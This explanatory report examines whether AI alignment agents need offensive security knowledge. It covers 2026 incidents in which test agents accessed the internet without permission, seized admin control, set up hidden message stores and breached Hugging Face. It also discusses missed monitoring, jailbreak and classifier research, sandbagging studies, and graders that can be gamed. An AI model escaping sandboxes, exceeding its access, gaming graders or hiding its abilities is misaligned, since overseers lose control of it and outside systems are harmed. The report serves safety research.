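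Log monitoring seems to have failed at OpenAI mainly because people misjudged what they saw. In late May, a team noticed that an agent had forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They closed the routes they knew of, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July alert didn't grasp the significance of the agents' unauthorised communication.

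OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Some agents wrote that an action was probably outside their task, and a monitor can catch that without any knowledge of exploits. It would need more of that knowledge to recognise an attack that an agent carried out without comment.

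Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A model reading every transcript as it was written could have raised the alarm in April. A restricted model could have done this for a rule as simple as "no internet access".

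### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Project Glasswing is the largest published example of AI systems doing defensive security. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 so that about 50 organisations could repair important software before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month using Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

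Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, including many that its own infrastructure relies on. The model rated 6,202 flaws high or critical in severity. By late May, specialists, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Sorting these reports requires offensive knowledge, because a flaw's severity depends on what an attacker could do with it.

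Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic had tried to reduce this model's security abilities during training, so a model that is weaker at attacks may still be useful for repairs. But it had still learned about security from its training text, and a model that hadn't might do worse. Anthropic also doesn't say how much people corrected the patches.

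Outsiders have questioned the project's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public lists did not add up to the 421 open-source fixes it claimed, though VulnCheck still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

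OpenAI and Anthropic also use this method on their own systems. After the July incident, OpenAI had its models search for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, and it is working towards automated attacks that continually test its defences. Anthropic has used its models to probe its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. A laboratory that removed hacking knowledge from every model it used internally would have to give up this testing or hire people, who would do it more slowly.

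### When safeguards blocked the responders

When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own systems, it had a record of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read quickly by hand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

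Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

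Safety classifiers caused this obstruction, and a laboratory can turn them off on its own models. If the laboratory had instead removed the model's knowledge of attacks, the model might process the log without refusing but miss the most important event. Responders might not notice the poor reconstruction until the intruder came back, whereas they notice a refusal immediately.

A responder also has a lot of general engineering to do. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They then rebuilt the compromised cluster. A restricted model could help with much of this work once someone had identified the affected accounts and machines.

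### Alignment research or a separate job

Whether an alignment research model needs offensive knowledge for this work depends partly on whether the work falls to alignment researchers or to security teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security, which prevents theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, from alignment, which keeps the models from causing harm of their own accord. Companies that train no models also block outbound traffic and restrict administrator accounts. When Anthropic decided in April to strengthen its defences, its security team led the effort, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. On this view, alignment researchers need secure systems but rely on others to secure them.

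The July incidents make that separation harder to maintain. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment failures: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its main test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that could not succeed legitimately kept looking for other ways, so part of the remedy is to remove impossible tasks and train models to stop when legitimate methods fail.

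Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Poor quality control in training can therefore make the model itself a security threat. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults including opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

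Finding such faults is alignment research by most definitions, and it mainly requires understanding how models learn. A restricted agent could probably do much of it, as the scoring tricks in the weak-to-strong project suggest. OpenAI also found that running its models with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Research on why that works would involve reading records of attacks, but a model with security knowledge could summarise them for the alignment agents.

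The two jobs depend on each other, but they can use different models. Separating the people who do them is riskier. OpenAI concluded from its missed warnings that incidents like this don't fit neatly into existing categories, and it now plans to specify which security, safety and alignment staff must respond. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic writes that both alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which takes expertise in both fields to design.

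### A security team with its own model

A large laboratory could give its alignment agents a restricted model and its security team a less restricted one, perhaps as two versions from a single training run. The security team would control the sandboxes and network limits, and the alignment agents would work inside them. OpenAI already prevents experiments from changing their own boundaries, so the agents would lose nothing that a careful laboratory allows them. If the restriction covered only exploit development and intrusion, which seem to overlap least with research programming, the agents could still write reasonably secure code.

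The main objection is that the security model becomes the laboratory's most dangerous model, because it knows how to attack and its job teaches it the laboratory's defences in detail. Probing sandboxes also resembles the hacking tests in which the July incidents happened. The laboratory could confine the model to copies of its systems and have it propose repairs for someone else to approve. Anthropic tells evaluators to instruct a model to stop and report if it escapes, which is sensible but works only if the model obeys.

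Restricting a capable model to a few trusted users also requires controlling who gets access. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model through a chain of breaches at third-party suppliers. A security model kept inside the laboratory would be less exposed to such breaches than one that a company shares with partners.

Small research groups can't easily copy this arrangement. A university team may have no security staff, and the person studying deception in models may also set up the server. Such a team depends on commercial models whose classifiers could block its work, as they blocked Hugging Face's. An alignment researcher who spends one week a year building a sandbox may not qualify for the exemptions that Anthropic gives security professionals. The team could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would then be keeping a model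 with offensive knowledge and few safeguards.

Many of the mistakes small groups make are simple, though. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents found a hacking test that somebody else had put online through the cloud company Modal. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had published an access point that required no login, so anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's sandboxes. The agents then used the sandboxes as a base for reaching other systems. Avoiding this mistake takes ordinary engineering knowledge, and a restricted model reviewing the set-up should be able to flag the missing login. Ready-made sandboxes maintained by specialists would also spare small groups most of the harder work of isolation.

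Researchers at large laboratories often build their own sandboxes because a new experiment may need an unusual tool or connection. OpenAI warns that people often create security gaps by accident, either because they lack the background to see that a change matters or because several harmless-looking changes combine. An alignment agent that knew nothing about attacks would be prone to the same mistakes and could make them much faster than a person. Anthropic partly addresses this by blocking outbound traffic from its clusters by default and automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. With these controls, an agent could change its experiment freely inside the security boundary and ask the security team only when it needed the boundary moved. This works less well for experiments on whether a model can escape, because the researcher is then studying the boundary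 itself.

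## Studying attacks on models and testing safeguards

Alignment researchers also attack models to learn how they fail and whether safeguards hold. This work draws mostly on machine learning, though some attacks also involve software security. Weapons content serves mainly as test material, because anyone who builds a defence against dangerous requests eventually has to test it with them.

### Four kinds of attack

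Jailbreaks work because refusal training leaves gaps. Researchers study where the gaps come from and how to close them, either by training the model further or by adding a classifier. These are machine-learning problems, although some of the test requests are about weapons. Safeguards can also fail because of ordinary software faults. During a contest to break Anthropic's classifiers, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. This made it seem that one entrant had found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions on a subject. A programmer could find that fault without knowing anything about weapons.

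Researchers who study prompt injection need machine learning to explain why a model obeys text on a web page as if its user had written it, and software knowledge to work out what the agent can then do, such as read private files or send messages. A developer can limit the harm by giving the agent fewer permissions, even if the model is still easy to fool. Researchers therefore need to understand how data and permissions pass between programs, though they rarely need to write an exploit. Weapons content has no particular role, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' ten-failure study worked with attacks in ordinary language.

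An attacker who poisons training data plants text in the corpus so that the model misbehaves, often only when a particular phrase appears. How much planted text this takes, and whether later training removes the effect, are machine-learning questions. Getting the text into the corpus may require breaking into a data store, which takes knowledge of software security, or only publishing a web page. Researchers choose which misbehaviour to plant, so they can study how the attack works just as well with a harmless one as with a dangerous one.

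*Model extraction* means copying a model through its public interface by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Researchers study how closely the copy matches the original and how a developer might detect the attempt, which requires machine learning and some traffic monitoring. Stealing the weights directly is a break-in, and preventing it is the security team's job. Researchers need weapons content only to test whether the copy inherits a dangerous ability. They could use another ability, such as medical diagnosis, to test whether abilities carry over at all.

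### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on safety classifiers is a well-documented case of safeguard research that uses weapons content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. Under its rules for chemical weapons, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help someone obtain restricted ones. A *helpful-only* model, which developers have trained to be useful but not to refuse, then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples to produce more, then fine-tune one classifier to screen users' questions and another to screen the answers as the model writes them.

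Most of the dangerous knowledge comes from the people who write the rules and from the helpful-only model. According to the paper's list of contributions, three of its 43 authors provided expertise on the areas of harm. Most of the others generated data, trained and tested classifiers, or built infrastructure. A restricted agent could do much of that work if a separate, unrestricted model wrote the examples. The agent shouldn't read the examples, though, because a filtered model can use hazardous facts that it finds in its prompt. The laboratory could let the agent start a training run on the file of examples but not open the file.

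The list of permitted subjects matters as well, because without it the classifiers refuse too much. Sharma and colleagues also trained the classifiers on harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic had chosen because it could safely disclose them. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

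In automated tests, a later version for chemical weapons blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusal training. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past this arrangement by having the model answer in coded language, which can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. The researchers therefore had one classifier read the question and answer together, which was more reliable but used 50% more compute.

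They reduced the computation needed by running a lighter check first. In the final system, this check is a *probe*, a simple formula that scores the guarded model's internal activity. Applying a probe to a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the result.

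The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
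| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in protection is less certain. With one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per 1,000, above the first system's rate. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of protection. Paid entrants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but expert attackers outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

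Most of the successor's improvements are machine learning techniques. Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, changed how its training weighted different parts of an answer, and searched for the best way to combine the probe with the larger classifier. A restricted agent could do all of this from numerical scores.

### Developing a safeguard on a harmless subject

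Because the rules are plain text, a laboratory could develop its classifiers on a harmless subject and substitute the weapons rules at the end. For example, it could forbid medicine and let a restricted agent build and attack the classifiers. Medicine is a sensible choice because, like virology, it is hard to separate from other subjects. A word such as "infection" appears in both permitted and forbidden text. A subject from children's stories, such as forests, is easier to separate, so a classifier that worked on it might do much worse on biology.

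The method would probably carry over to weapons better than the results. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to rules covering all four kinds of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, more than four times the increase they saw with the chemical rules alone. If two sets of weapons rules differ by that much, a refusal rate measured on medicine is a poor guide to either. The laboratory would have to reset the thresholds using real weapons material and closely related harmless science. Cunningham and colleagues found, for instance, that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which tests on cookery or fiction would not have shown.

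Researchers can answer some questions about jailbreaks without asking a model about weapons. To measure how much two jailbreaks damaged a model's reasoning, Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer but makes it much worse at science is less useful to someone building a weapon.

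### Testing for dangerous abilities

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. They need to measure the model's ability in the dangerous subject itself. A medical exam score, for example, would be a poor reason to release or withhold a model that might help someone work with a pathogen.

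Such an evaluation can still need little expertise to run. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine what a model knows with how willing it is to help:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP biology × share of dangerous requests the model answers

A model that knows 70% of the answers but complies with 10% of the requests scores 0.07, and it would score 0.70 if it lost its safeguards and complied with everything. The researchers used an existing safety classifier, LlamaGuard, to select the WMDP questions that it rated as dangerous, then rephrased them as open-ended questions. When they removed the safeguards from models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the larger models scored higher.

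Once specialists have written WMDP and its answer key, a restricted agent could run this whole procedure, but the measure is crude. It makes no correction for guessing, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would score 0.25. The toolkit also doesn't check whether answers to open questions are correct, so a model that confidently described an unworkable procedure would count as fully compliant. The score is useful for comparing models or tracking how much safeguards achieve, but a decision about one very capable model requires someone who can read its answers and tell whether they would work. Writing harder questions when WMDP becomes too easy for models requires the same expertise, which a restricted agent would lack.

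### Models that hide what they know

An evaluation also fails if the model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Studies of sandbagging often use WMDP, since dangerous knowledge is what a model would have most reason to hide. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), researchers give models WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The prompt warns that a model that shows advanced knowledge will be deleted, and it names one wrong answer. The researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the warning. A model could choose the named answer without knowing the right one, so the experiment depends much more on the warning than on the subject of the questions.

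The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids weapons content by using harmless questions and describing them to the model as part of a fictional dangerous capability evaluation. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the description, so the researchers also record whether the model's reasoning expresses doubt. A model that knows a lot about weapons may be the hardest to persuade, because it can tell that the questions are harmless.

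Other work can be done without mentioning danger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which had learned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find those two. The tests covered common-sense reasoning, code completion, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe and a hacking exercise in which the model searches a practice system for a hidden piece of text. Only the hacking exercise drew on any of the three dangerous subjects.

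The second team judged one of the five models correctly at first, and two of the five after receiving permission to train them. Training was better at restoring hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test.

This contest also shows a limit of harmless tests. One model underperformed only on the hacking exercise, and examples from tests on which a model was not holding back did not restore its ability on the tests where it was. A laboratory can therefore develop its methods on tic-tac-toe and science questions, but to check whether a model is hiding knowledge of pathogens, it probably needs at least one correct answer about pathogens, which a specialist could supply. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that learned to underperform through a password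 may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to protect its own goals.

Sandbagging can also affect safety work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is about models that hold back on tasks such as security review, monitoring or alignment research, where no answer key exists and a person or a weaker model checks the results. In its test, a model searches code for flaws and is meant to keep quiet about the ones that are hard to find. Much of this research could use ordinary programming mistakes instead of security flaws, but they would be a weaker test of whether a model conceals a flaw that it could later use to escape.

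In all these studies, the model under test has to have the ability it hides. A restricted model could run the experiments, but it would be a poor test subject for WMDP questions because its low score would reflect a real lack of knowledge.

### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Researchers who study removing knowledge from models have the most experience with harmless substitutes. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their substitute because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and at smaller sizes a medical exam gave a clearer signal than a weapons test would have. Roland and colleagues used the programming language Lisp and topics from children's stories alongside real virology and cybersecurity papers.

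These substitutes are good enough to test whether a method removes one subject and spares others, and how quickly retraining brings the subject back. They also let researchers publish their data and examine the wrong answers in detail. Each has weaknesses as a model of weapons knowledge. A topic in children's stories involves few facts and little reasoning, and Lisp overlaps with other programming languages. Medicine is a better match for biology, but much more has been written about it than about hazardous protocols, and rare facts may be easier to remove.

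Testing a removal method on a harmless substitute subject can't show whether enough dangerous knowledge has been removed. If a model's knowledge of medicine falls to the level of a much smaller model, a researcher can report that the method works. Whether the same reduction in virology would stop someone from building a weapon depends on which facts remain and how hard the missing ones are to find. The WMDP benchmark measures this only in part, because its questions deliberately cover material near the real hazard rather than the hazard itself. A laboratory could do nearly all development on medicine, use WMDP for a later check, and ask specialists to examine the final model under controlled conditions.

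### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

A model can recognise a subject even when text about it was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their filtered models, and these separated medical words from other words almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model. The gap was smaller for larger models. This is enough for a model to refuse a whole subject, as their refusal experiment showed, but probably not to separate dangerous questions about it from routine ones.

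The same limitation would affect a probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system, because a probe can use only what the guarded model represents internally. Someone developing a probe for a commercial model with biology knowledge should therefore test it on a model that also has that knowledge. Almost any safeguard would look effective on a model that can't answer dangerous questions.

A separate classifier seems to need good labels more than deep knowledge. In Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment, Chen and colleagues tried exposing a "canary" model to harmful documents and flagging any text it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Two simpler approaches, one using written rules and the other labelled examples, did better on their test documents. When Rathi and Radford made half of their classifier's pretraining text biomedical, its F1 score barely changed, rising from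 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and falling from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. All of these classifiers began from models with some general knowledge of science, so the experiments don't show that a classifier could do without any.

### Who judges the answers

A person or a model still has to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues used a language model. They had a helpful-only model answer each question several times and made a marking scheme from the points its answers had in common. The grader then counted how many of those points an entrant's answer covered. The same method would suit a restricted agent's experiments.

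Many of the contest's highest-scoring reports came from entrants who exploited the grader's marking scheme instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained answers so long that they touched on enough points to score well. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grader had difficulty telling harmless background knowledge from information somebody could act on, which could make scores too high or too low.

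Marking against a model's own answers measures how much of the unguarded model's answer got past the safeguard, which is the right measure for comparing two safeguards. But if the unguarded model is wrong about a procedure, an answer that repeats its mistake scores well and helps nobody, while a better procedure that an attacker finds by another route may score badly. Only someone who knows the subject would notice either error.

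The same is true of any estimate of real risk. Sharma and colleagues sketch a calculation in which a weapon takes N steps and an attacker gets a detailed answer about each with probability 0.6. Ignoring the partial answers that their version allows, the chance of getting every step in detail is

chance of all steps = 0.6^N

For ten steps this is about 0.6%. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. In their contest, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. If an attacker already knows nine of the steps and needs help with one, the chance is 60%. A specialist has to judge which case is realistic and choose test questions that match it. This conflicts with the need for questions that are safe to show to hundreds of outsiders.

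Outside experts could write the rules, pick the questions and check a sample of the grader's decisions, which takes less time than grading everything. If they review 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, the grader's error rate is probably below 1%. But that estimate applies to typical answers, and an agent that optimises against the grader will search for unusual ones, as the contest entrants did. The experts should therefore also read the highest-scoring answers, and the laboratory should keep the marking scheme and detailed scores away from the agent. It should also limit the number of submissions, because the agents in the weak-to-strong project worked out answers from scores alone.
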